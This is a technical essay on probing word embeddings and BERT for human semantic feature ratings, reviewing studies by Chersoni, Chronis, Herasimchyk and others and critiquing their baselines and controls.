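A sigmoid output can't exceed 1, so a network that predicts ratings needs a different last step. It can use the weighted sum as the predicted rating, or it can multiply the sigmoid by 6, which keeps every prediction within the 0-to-6 scale. The usual loss is the mean squared error. If a network predicts 4.85 for the dog's Vision, 1.60 for Bright and 1.35 for Cognition, the errors are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the mean of their squares is 0.50. Ratings aren't divided into positives and negatives, so the network needs no class weights or thresholds.

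Training with squared error leads the network to predict an average rating when the vectors don't distinguish between words. Suppose two such words have taste ratings of 6 and 0. The loss for a shared output p is [(p − 6)² + p²]/2. Its derivative is 2p − 6, so the loss is smallest at p = 3, the average of the two ratings. An output of 3 can therefore mean that a word has a moderate taste, or that its vector doesn't indicate whether it has a strong taste or none.

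Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the ratings. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting a feature's average. Researchers also use rank correlations, either across words for each feature or across features for each word. A high correlation across features is easier to get because some features have high ratings for most words, so a mapping that predicted each feature's average rating for every word would score above zero.

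### Ten kinds of vector compared

Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, predicted the ratings from ten kinds of embedding. They trained eight static ones on the same 3.9 billion words of web text and Wikipedia, so differences between these come from the method, not the text. Some used the two words on either side as context, and others used words with a grammatical link to the target. For the contextual models ELMo and BERT, they averaged each word's vectors over 1,000 Wikipedia sentences.

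They mapped vectors to ratings with partial least squares regression, a linear method that compresses a vector into a few weighted sums, chosen to vary with the ratings as closely as possible, and predicts all 65 ratings from those sums. They used 30 sums, which limits overfitting when there are so few words. They left out one entry, a repeated word, which left 534. For each word, they fitted the mapping on the other 533 and predicted the ratings of the held-out word. They then ranked all 534 real rating profiles by cosine similarity to the prediction and recorded the rank of the correct one.

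| Vectors | Right word first | Right word in top ten | Explained variance | Correlation per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 30% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Skip-gram, labelled grammatical links | 23% | 74% | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| ELMo | 22% | 68% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 20% | 70% | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Skip-gram, two-word window | 19% | 64% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GloVe | 18% | 58% | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Compressed counts, two-word window | 14% | 57% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
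| Random | 0% | 1% | −0.73 | −0.01 |

Some of this success requires only the word's category. Binder and colleagues sorted their words into 31 groups, such as animals, vehicles and emotions. A mapping that always found the right group but ranked the words within it at random would put the right word first about 6% of the time and in the top ten about 54% of the time. GloVe's top-ten score of 58% is barely above that. The first-place scores are better evidence that the vectors carry some information that separates words within these groups, since every kind of vector in the table except the random one at least doubles the 6%. That information may only be about narrower groups, such as stringed instruments.

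### Which features are easy to predict?

The best-predicted domains were thought, cause and social life, along with taste, which has only one feature. Spatial and temporal features were among the hardest to predict. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that people learn abstract words largely from language, so text contains much of what matters about those words, whereas knowledge of space and the senses also requires experience.

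The individual features fit this explanation less well. Color, Shape, Motion, Loud, Music and the spatial features Landmark and Scene were easy to predict, but Bright and Dark were hard. Fast was easier than Slow, and negative emotions were easier than positive ones.

The good result for Color is compatible with the poor results for "red" and "yellow" in Sommerauer's experiments. Abstract things rarely have a characteristic colour, so a mapping can predict Color ratings fairly well by separating abstract nouns from concrete ones. Binder and colleagues found that 57 of the 65 features differ between those two groups. The correlation across all the words can therefore be high even if predictions are poor within a group such as animals. Computing the correlation within each group would show whether they are.

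In *Seeing What Tastes Good*, Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025) found signs of the same problem with 278 yes-or-no properties. The more a property's examples fell into a single category, the better linear probes predicted it, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.58 for the text models.

### Using the ratings to explain other classifiers

Chersoni and colleagues also used predicted ratings to study probes. They trained logistic regressions on the static vectors for 26 tasks, such as separating animate from inanimate nouns or recognising verbs of cooking. For each task, they trained a second classifier on the predicted ratings and noted which features had the largest weights. For cooking verbs, the top five were Taste, Temperature, Smell, Head (actions of the face or mouth) and Practice (personal experience of using something).

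They then compared each task's top features with those of its positive and negative words, and measured how much more the positive words' features overlapped with the task's. Probes were more accurate on tasks where this gap was larger. The rank correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.65 to 0.78 for GloVe, fastText and the skip-gram vectors, but only 0.23 to 0.43 for the compressed counts.

This doesn't show that the original probes relied on taste or temperature. The predicted ratings are a linear function of the same vectors, so classes that lie far apart in the original space will often lie far apart in the ratings too. The method is more useful for suggesting why a particular error occurred. For example, a probe on fastText vectors failed to recognise "keen" as a verb for making a sound. The word's predicted profile was high on Cognition, Social and Pleasant, which fits the adjective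 "keen" but not the rare verb meaning "to wail".

### One rating, many occurrences

BERT could in principle separate the two uses of "keen", because it gives each occurrence its own vector. But the ratings are for whole words, so individual occurrences have no labels. Averaging a word's vectors over sentences produces one vector per word, but mixes the senses again.

Turton, Vinson and Smith (2020), in *Deriving Contextualised Semantic Features from BERT (and Other Transformer Model) Embeddings*, measured that loss. Using a network with three hidden layers and embeddings averaged over 250 random sentences, they explained 0.679 of the variance with the best layer of BERT-large. This rose to 0.729 when they instead hand-picked ten sentences per word to match the rated sense, such as sentences about limbs for "arm". They inferred that sense from the ratings, so their choice of sentences used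 some information about the values being predicted.

The choice of layer matters too. In Turton and colleagues' experiment, scores generally rose through the layers and then fell, so the final layer may not be the best one to read. Chersoni and colleagues used the final layer, which may be why BERT and ELMo seemed no better than good static vectors on most measures. Oneata and colleagues averaged several layers of a newer model, Gemma, and got a typical error of 0.67 points on 155 of Binder's words, compared with 0.89 for GloVe.

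Language models also split rare words into pieces and give each piece a vector. "Eggplant" may become "egg" and "plant", neither of which names the vegetable. Researchers can average the pieces' vectors or use only the last one, which in left-to-right models can reflect the earlier pieces. Oneata and colleagues got much better results from the last piece with Gemma, but used the average with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Comparisons between models therefore depend partly on how well the researchers chose the method for each.

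### Training on words, reading occurrences

In *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*, Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) trained a network to predict feature ratings for words. They collected up to 200 occurrences of each rated word, took their vectors from BERT's eighth layer and grouped these into five clusters, which roughly correspond to different uses. The network has one hidden layer and learns how much weight to give each cluster, so it can favour those that fit the rated sense. This reduced the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.82. They then applied the trained network to single occurrences, since it can take the vector of any occurrence as input.

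To check whether the predicted ratings follow a word's sense in context, the researchers compared about a million pairs of occurrences of the same noun. The similarity of the predicted ratings correlated at 0.30 with the closeness of the two senses in WordNet. The correlation was 0.41 for BERT's own vectors, so reducing them to 65 ratings loses some of the differences between senses.

One of their experiments tests whether a noun seems more alive as the subject of a sentence than as its object. They took 486 sentences such as "Finally a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" and swapped the two nouns, giving "Finally a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". In the original sentences, subjects had higher predicted values than objects for Biomotion (moving like a living thing), Body and Human. After the swap, these values fell for nouns that became objects and rose for nouns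 that became subjects.

A classifier using the predicted ratings distinguished subjects from objects 80% of the time in the original sentences and 73% in the swapped ones. Another correctly identified whether a noun came from an original or a swapped sentence about 70% of the time. The predicted ratings thus reflect both the noun's grammatical role and much of its usual meaning.

Comparing the same word in two positions removes one common doubt about probes, because the network is identical in both cases and a change in its output must come from a change in BERT's vector. It is less certain that the feature names describe that change accurately. People, animals and body parts share many features in the ratings, so a rise in "Biomotion" may only mean that the vector has moved towards words for living things in general.

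### When London is a person

Ranganathan, Jha and colleagues (2025) turned this method into a software library, *semantic-features*. A user supplies a text collection, a set of ratings and a language model. The program averages each word's vectors and trains a multi-layer perceptron on them with mean squared error, trying up to 100 combinations of hidden-layer size, batch size and learning rate. An online demonstration offers 117 trained networks that predict Binder's ratings or one of two sets of feature norms from the layers of BERT and two of its variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Models that process text only from left to right are a poor fit for the method, because their vector for "London" in "I sent London the letter" can't reflect the words that follow.

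That sentence is their case study. A recipient placed directly after the verb normally has to be able to possess something, which suggests a person called London. In "I sent the letter to London", it is more likely to be the city. The predictions from BERT's eighth layer move in the expected direction:

| Feature | "I sent London the letter" | "I sent the letter to London" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
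| Biomotion | 1.19 | 0.43 | +0.76 |
| Body | 1.00 | 0.26 | +0.74 |
| Speech | 0.68 | 0.13 | +0.55 |
| Face | 0.71 | 0.19 | +0.52 |
| Human | 0.89 | 0.48 | +0.41 |
| Landmark | 1.83 | 3.43 | −1.60 |
| Scene | 2.59 | 4.43 | −1.84 |

Even in the first sentence, London scores higher on both place features than on any person feature. A classifier with a threshold would probably label it a place both times and miss the shift.

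Ranganathan and colleagues repeated the test on 450 pairs of sentences. The person features changed as expected in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and layer, with particularly large changes in layers 6 to 9. But the pairs combine only 15 names with six verbs and five senders, so they are far from 450 independent tests. The experiment also doesn't include names that can only refer to people, such as "Peter". If such names also gained place features after "to", the shift would reflect the preposition rather than a new reading of the name.

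### Describing how meanings change

Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, applied the ratings to changes in word meaning over time. They averaged BERT's final-layer vectors for each rated word over a corpus of American English. They then trained two mappings from these averages to the 65 ratings, one with no hidden layer and one with four, both ending in a sigmoid multiplied by 6. The mean squared error on held-out words was 0.569 with no hidden layer and 0.689 with four. The larger network has about 319,000 weights and biases but only about 31,000 ratings to learn from.

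Chronis and colleagues got the opposite ranking, with errors of 0.82 for their network and 2.32 for partial least squares. But the simple mapping got an error of 0.569 without a hidden layer, so their comparison is weak evidence that the task needs one.

Oda and colleagues first tested whether the predicted ratings can measure how much a word has changed. They used 37 words that people had scored for change between 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. For each word, they averaged the distance between every occurrence in one period and every occurrence in the other. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.667 for the predicted ratings and 0.645 for BERT's original vectors. With 37 words, a difference of 0.022 could easily be chance, and 0.667 was the best of 12 combinations of mapping and distance measure. Still, the result suggests that reducing 768 numbers to 65 loses little of the information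 needed for this task. The network with hidden layers did worse, at 0.442 to 0.587.

The ratings can also show what changed in a word's meaning. The researchers subtracted a word's average profile in the 1910s from its profile in the 2000s. "Plane" gained Motion, Audition and Path as its meaning shifted from flat surfaces to aircraft. "Terrific" gained Pleasant and Happy and lost Harm and Fearful. "Bluegrass" moved from plants towards sound. But "explorer" lost human features because of the web browser Internet Explorer, so a profile can also change when a new product name becomes common.

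They then scored 8,570 words by the largest rise in any positive feature and, separately, in any negative one. "Terrific" had the highest positive score, which is a good sign for the method. About half the words had a positive score above zero and about 75% had a negative score above zero, so they conclude that meanings tend to get worse. The scoring favours that result because it takes the largest rise among two positive features but among seven negative ones, and more features give more chances of a rise. If each feature were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 75% of words would have a positive score above zero and 99% would have a negative score above zero. Related features move together, which lowers both figures. The two positive features, Pleasant and Happy, overlap more than any other pair in Binder's data, so one would expect about half the words to have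 a positive score above zero even without any trend.

The 8,570 words leave out every word that BERT splits into pieces. Rare and new words are the most likely to be split, so the study misses many of the words whose meanings might be changing fastest.

### What 535 rated words can support

Ratings show how strongly each feature applies to a word, and they cover verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns. This makes them suitable for comparing two uses of a word, but they are much less specific than a concept list. The 65 features would hardly separate a province from a district, two concepts that the 637-concept network recognised fairly well. The features are also not all independent, since Binder and colleagues found that 16 underlying factors account for 81% of the variation.

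With about 29 raters per word, the average ratings are fairly reliable, so the main limit is the number of words. The set has 30 animals but only 13 adjectives for abstract properties and five verbs for abstract actions. Many features also have high ratings in only one or two categories. For Music, the obvious one is the 20 musical instruments. When Chersoni and colleagues predicted the ratings of one instrument, the other 19 were still in the training data, so the mapping could succeed by recognising instruments. Leaving out all 20 at once would test whether it can find a connection with music from words such as "concert" or "loud". Accurate predictions alone don't show that a mapping has found such a connection, since *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) reports that similar mappings can also predict nonsense ratings.

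Predicting ratings for words in context means extrapolating further from the data, because the training vectors are averages over many sentences and a single occurrence can lie well outside the range they cover. A predicted 1.19 for London's Biomotion is therefore not a reliable estimate of what people would answer, even if the change from 0.43 is real. Chronis and colleagues note that no dataset of ratings for words in context exists. Binder's procedure could produce one with little change, because the raters already saw each word in a sentence. One group could rate London in the first letter sentence and another group could rate it in the second, to show whether people's ratings shift as the predictions from BERT do.

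## Random and scrambled features as a test of the method

A method that finds human features in word vectors should fail when given nonsense features. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues tested this with two common mappings, partial least squares and a network with one hidden layer. Random features scored well above zero, and ratings computed from word lengths scored nearly as high as real ones. The researchers correctly conclude that a good score doesn't show that the vectors contain the features, but some of their results have simpler explanations than the ones they give.

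### Three sets of features

The word vectors came from BERT's input layer, before the network adds any information from the rest of the sentence, so they are in effect static embeddings. Each has 768 numbers. The researchers predicted three sets of features from them:

- **The McRae norms** cover 541 concrete nouns and 2,526 features. The value of a feature is the number of people, out of 30, who listed it for the word. Rosenfeld and Erk (2022), in *An analysis of property inference methods*, give the example of "knife", which 19 people called a utensil and 14 called dangerous. A word has 13.4 features on average.
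- **The Buchanan norms** cover 4,436 words, including verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, and 3,981 features. The features are single words, so "found in kitchens" becomes "found" and "kitchen". A word has 15.6 on average.
- **The Binder ratings** contributed 534 words and the 62 features with no missing values.

For the McRae and Buchanan norms, the score is F1 for the ten features with the highest predicted values. If c of the ten are correct and the word has n features in the norm, F1 is 2c/(10 + n). A perfect list for a word with 13.4 features would score only about 0.85, because the list is limited to ten features. For the Binder ratings, the score is the rank correlation between predicted and real ratings. All scores are for words left out of training, with a tenth of the words left out at a time.

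### Partial least squares and the narrow layer

Partial least squares, which Chersoni and colleagues used for the Binder ratings, finds its weighted sums one pair at a time. It first finds the weighted sum of vector numbers and the weighted sum of features that vary together most strongly across the training words. It then removes what the sum of vector numbers accounts for and repeats this until it has k pairs. A linear regression predicts the features from the k sums of vector numbers.

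Suppose four words have vectors of two numbers, and people have listed three features for them:

| Word | Vector | Utensil | Animal | Sharp | Predicted "sharp", k = 1 | Predicted "sharp", k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| fork | (2, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| dog | (−2, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| cat | (−2, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.25 |

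The first sum is almost the same as the vector's first number, which separates utensils from animals. With this sum alone, the mapping predicts "utensil" and "animal" nearly perfectly, but it gives "knife" and "fork" about the same value for "sharp" and needs another sum to give them different values. A mapping with too few sums therefore learns categories first and gives members of the same category similar values for individual features.

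Like partial least squares, a network with one hidden layer of k units passes everything through k numbers. Without its activation function (tanh, which flattens large values), the network would be a linear mapping whose k sums minimise the squared error. Partial least squares instead chooses its sums by how strongly they vary with the features. The two methods scored about the same, with 0.25 for partial least squares and 0.23 for the network on McRae, 0.18 and 0.17 on Buchanan, and 0.74 and 0.71 on Binder.

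The best values of k were 25 for McRae, 80 for Buchanan and 20 for Binder. Earlier work often used 50 to 300, and Chronis and colleagues tried only 50, 100 and 300. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that this causes overfitting. On the McRae norms, raising k from 25 to 300 sums reduced the squared error on training words from 0.59 to 0.19 but increased it on test words from 0.67 to 0.93.

However, the wide layer hardly affected the ranking of features. F1 on test words fell from 0.25 to 0.24 with partial least squares and rose from 0.23 to 0.26 with the network. On the Buchanan norms, it rose by 0.03 with both methods. Overfitting is therefore a serious problem for predicting accurate feature values, but a much smaller one for picking the top ten features.

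### The nonsense features

The researchers repeated the mapping with different inputs or features. In one test, they used the real features as both input and output, to see how well the method does with perfect information. In another, they gave each word the same number of features as before but chose them at random. They also filled the whole table of words and features with random numbers, and finally with the difference in length between each word and the feature's name. For example, the value for "Dog" and "Vision" is 3, because "Dog" has three letters and "Vision" has six.

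| Features predicted | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (rank correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real features, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real features, from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Randomly reassigned features, from BERT | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Random numbers, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences in length, from BERT | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |

The paper's text gives 0.73 instead of 0.71 for the last result, but in its table 0.73 is the score for predicting the length differences from themselves.

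Herasimchyk and colleagues treat the second row as an upper limit set by the method. BERT's scores on the McRae and Buchanan norms are close to this limit, so the researchers argue the scores can't show how much the vectors and the norms have in common.

### A limit for one set-up

Predicting features from themselves should be easy, since the right rule is to copy each input to the matching output. That rule would score about 0.85 on the McRae norms. Partial least squares scored 0.27, presumably because it had to pass 2,526 features through the same 25 sums. This bottleneck limits performance even on words the mapping was trained on. With BERT vectors as input, F1 on those words was 0.33 with 25 sums and 0.79 with 300.

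Rare features also lower the limit. In the McRae norms, 67% of the features occur with only one word. When that word is in the test set, the feature is absent from the training set, so no classifier can learn it from these labels. But these features account for only about 23% of the labels, and the average word has around ten other features, which is enough to fill the list. The narrow layer and the small number of examples for the remaining features must therefore explain most of the gap between 0.27 and 0.85.

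A classifier with a wider layer, or one trained on more words, could have a much higher limit. The limit also may not explain BERT's low score, since widening the layer to 300 removed most of the restriction and the test score stayed at about 0.25. Predicting the features from themselves with 300 sums would probably score well above 0.27, leaving a clear gap between that score and BERT's, but the paper doesn't report this.

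As the paper warns, the scores of 0.25 and 0.18 don't show that BERT represents the McRae features better than the Buchanan ones, because the norms differ in their words, features and limits. Gaps in the norms also lower the scores. Chronis and colleagues note that mappings often predict plausible features that people didn't list, such as "has teeth" for "cat".

### Scoring without looking at the word

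The F1 of 0.10 for randomly reassigned McRae features is surprisingly high. If every feature were equally likely to be selected, the training words would not help predict the features of the test words. Each predicted feature would have a 13.4/2,526, or 0.5%, chance of being right, and the expected F1 would be about 0.005 for any classifier.

The result for random features makes more sense if common features were more likely to be chosen, as they would be if the program drew from the list of word-feature pairs. The paper describes choosing "out of all possible features", however, which suggests equal chances. If common features were favored, a mapping could predict the ten most common features for every word. To score 0.10, it would need about 1.2 correct features per word, so those ten would have to apply to an average of 63 words each. This is plausible, because about a fifth of the McRae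 features supply two thirds of the labels. The code is published, so someone could check how it draws the features.

If this explanation is right, 0.10 is roughly the score you would get by ignoring the word, and the method isn't finding patterns in noise. The mapping from BERT gets about 2.9 of its ten features right with the real norm, so the vectors add nearly two correct features per word. The paper should have reported a baseline that always predicts the ten most common features. Its table of random numbers can't replace that baseline, because the table has no common features to guess.

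Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) write in a follow-up, *LLMs Explain't*, that shuffled features "reached nearly the same scores" as real ones. Their table doesn't support this, because it repeats the earlier figures, in which the shuffled scores are between 33% and 41% of the real ones.

The same kind of guessing may explain the Binder results. Long feature names differ a lot in length from most words, so they get high values for almost every word. "Temperature", for example, gets 8 for "dog" and 7 for "love", while "Vision" gets 3 and 2. A mapping that gave every word the average value of each feature would put these two features in the right order for both words. Herasimchyk and colleagues suspect that the many tied values also distort the correlation.

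Real ratings have the same weakness, and the paper doesn't report how well the average ratings alone would do, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.74 depends on BERT. Chersoni and colleagues' correlations for each feature across words avoid this problem because a constant prediction doesn't correlate with anything, so the test with word lengths doesn't undermine those results.

The paper doesn't explain how the Binder ratings were reassigned. If each feature kept its own set of values and these were only shuffled among the words, each feature's average would stay the same, and 0.30 would be another score that can be reached by predicting those averages for every word.

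### Scrambled hypernyms

For the McRae norms, the researchers also tried replacing only a word's hypernyms, the categories it belongs to. "Raven" would lose bird, animal and scavenger and might gain fruit, musical instrument and building. They expected F1 to drop a lot, since word vectors reflect categories especially well, but it fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They take this as evidence that the score is insensitive to essential knowledge about words.

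The overall score is a poor measure of this because the other features were still correct. The paper doesn't give the hypernyms' share of the labels, but three out of 13.4 would be 22%. The list also always has ten places, so when the mapping can no longer predict "bird", a feature such as "has feathers" can take its place and may well be right.

If the mapping had found one correct hypernym per word, and each were then replaced by another feature with a 30% chance of being right, F1 would fall by about 0.06. It actually fell by only 0.02, which is still somewhat surprising. Scoring the hypernyms separately would show whether the mapping predicts real ones better than scrambled ones. If it does, the mapping is sensitive to categories, even though the overall F1 barely changes.

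### Does the mapping recover only similarity?

Herasimchyk and colleagues then test whether a word's predicted features give it the right neighbours. They measure neighbourhood accuracy, the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours in the real norm that are also among the ten words nearest to its predicted features, by cosine similarity.

| Features predicted | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
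| Real features, from BERT | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Real features, from themselves | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Randomly reassigned features, from BERT | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Differences in length, from BERT | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The scores for random features are exactly what guessing would produce if the program looked for neighbours only within one test set. A tenth of the McRae norms is about 54 words, so choosing ten of the other 53 at random would be right 19% of the time. For Buchanan, it would be ten out of 443, or 2%. The scores for shuffled features, which Abdelhalim and colleagues call competitive, are no better than chance. The 0.18 for Buchanan is more impressive than it looks, because it is eight times the chance level, while the 0.37 for McRae is only twice.

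The length differences score above chance on all three norms. This may be because BERT is more likely to split long words into several pieces, and the researchers averaged the pieces' vectors, which could leave a trace of the word's length.

On this measure, real features did clearly better than every replacement. The researchers conclude that the mapping captures which words are similar but not the particular features that make them similar. Two animals share many features because they are both animals, so a mapping that identifies animals will place them close together even if it can't identify which of them has stripes.

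The conclusion is plausible, but neighbourhood accuracy can't establish it. A mapping that predicted every feature correctly would also get every neighbour right, so a good score is compatible with both explanations. The low F1 scores don't distinguish between them either, because a narrow layer can't reproduce most individual features even when it receives them as input.

Methods that use nothing but similarity provide better evidence. Rosenfeld and Erk describe one from 2012, which predicts the value of a feature for a new word e as

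v(e) = Σ v(c) · cos(c, e)^λ

where the sum runs over the known words c, v(c) is the feature's value for c, and a larger λ reduces the influence of distant words. Suppose "dog" has a cosine of 0.8 with "cat" and 0.2 with "truck", and λ is 3. The weights are 0.512 and 0.008, so "dog" gets nearly all its features from "cat". It correctly gets "has claws", but it also gets "meows".

Label propagation repeats this step, passing features between similar words until the values settle. Chronis and colleagues compared it with the other two methods, scoring the ranked features by mean average precision. With several BERT vectors per word, partial least squares scored 0.33 on the McRae norms, the network 0.32 and label propagation 0.31. On the Buchanan norms, they scored 0.37, 0.26 and 0.32. Similarity alone therefore gives scores close to those of the trained mappings, at least on the McRae norms.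 The trained mappings may use more than similarity, but their scores provide little evidence of it.

A feature can have good neighbours even when a network recovers it poorly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studies a different kind of network, an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Features clustered by subject, such as medicine or astronomy, even when the network recovered less than 30% of their variance. According to the paper, the network first learns directions shared by many features and then places rarer features along them. The mapping in the "knife" example likewise gives "fork" half a point for being sharp.

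### Common features, one at a time

Features that apply to many words are a fairer test. In *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations*, Quigley (2026) used GloVe and word2vec vectors to predict each of the 76 McRae features that apply to at least 15 words. Separate logistic regressions for each feature had a median AUC of 0.95 with GloVe and 0.96 with word2vec on held-out words, so for a typical feature, a word with the feature outranked a word without it about 95% of the time.

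As a control, Quigley replaced the word vectors with random ones and used linear regression to predict each feature's value (0 or 1). This did slightly worse than always predicting the average. Real GloVe vectors explained about 28% of the variance, and real word2vec vectors explained about 21%. So the real vectors contain information that helps predict common features of new words, and guessing common features can't account for these results.

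The information the classifier uses may still be about categories. Suppose a feature applies to 20 of 530 words, and all 20 are among the 70 mammals. A classifier that detects mammals but ranks them in random order would place each word with the feature above all 460 non-mammals and, on average, above half of the 50 other mammals. Its AUC would be (460 + 25)/510, or about 0.95, without any information about the feature itself.

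Quigley's other results fit this explanation. Category features, such as being a musical instrument, were much easier to predict than attributes, and colour and size were the hardest. With GloVe, the linear regression explained about 58% of the variance for category features and 24% for attributes. A network with 64 hidden units didn't achieve a higher AUC than logistic regression, so the classifier's linearity probably isn't the only reason attributes were hard to predict.

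### Concepts with at least 100 instances

The 637 concepts from the Microsoft graph each have at least 100 instances, which avoids the problem of features that occur only once. A narrow hidden layer could still limit the network. One could check this by training a network of the same shape to predict the multi-hot labels from themselves. An F1 close to 1 on held-out words would show that the layer is wide enough.

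Guessing common concepts can't explain the network's F1 of 0.22. A typical concept applies to one word in 525, so a network that ignored the word and assigned each concept a probability equal to its frequency would stay far below the threshold of 0.5. But such guessing could help explain ranked lists, such as the top ten concepts for "listening". Readers need the ten most common concepts for comparison, because a few of them may appear in many words' lists.

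Concepts with more members are harder for a classifier to memorise. Quigley tested whether a linear boundary could separate the words that have a feature from those that don't when the classifier was trained on every word. Even random vectors allowed this for all 76 McRae features, so a perfect fit to the training words is not evidence that word vectors encode those features. The second dataset had about 6,000 nouns and up to 171 WordNet categories with 30 to 500 members. With random vectors, no category with more than 63 members was separable. With GloVe and word2vec vectors, every category with up to 100 members was separable, as were most of the larger ones.

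These categories are the closest match to the 637 concepts, and the pattern of successes is similar. Administrative and geographic categories were among the easiest to predict, and abstract nouns such as "idea" and "information" were the hardest. The 637-concept network likewise did well on "province" and "district" and failed on "legend". The median AUC was again about 0.95, which is compatible with an F1 of 0.22 because negatives far outnumber positives. A classifier with an AUC of 0.95 could accept 88% of a concept's members and 12% of all other words. With 524 negatives for every positive, only 1.4% of the words it accepted would be correct.

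The objection about similarity also applies fully here. If the network labels "Ontario" a province because its vector is close to those of other provinces, it may have learned nothing more specific about provinces. This matters less for categories than for attributes, since members of a category tend to have similar vectors anyway, but it matters a great deal for overlapping concepts such as "dish" and "meal".

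Shuffling the labels among all the words would be a weak control, because F1 would fall to almost zero for any network that uses the vectors. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks don't suit new words. A stricter control would be to swap each word's label with a close neighbour's, separately within the training and test sets, and train a new network. The swap would keep the concepts' frequencies and the broad regions of the space but break the link between a word and its own concepts. If F1 stayed near 0.22, the original network would have learned little beyond which region a word is in. A large drop would show that the vectors also help distinguish a word from its neighbours.
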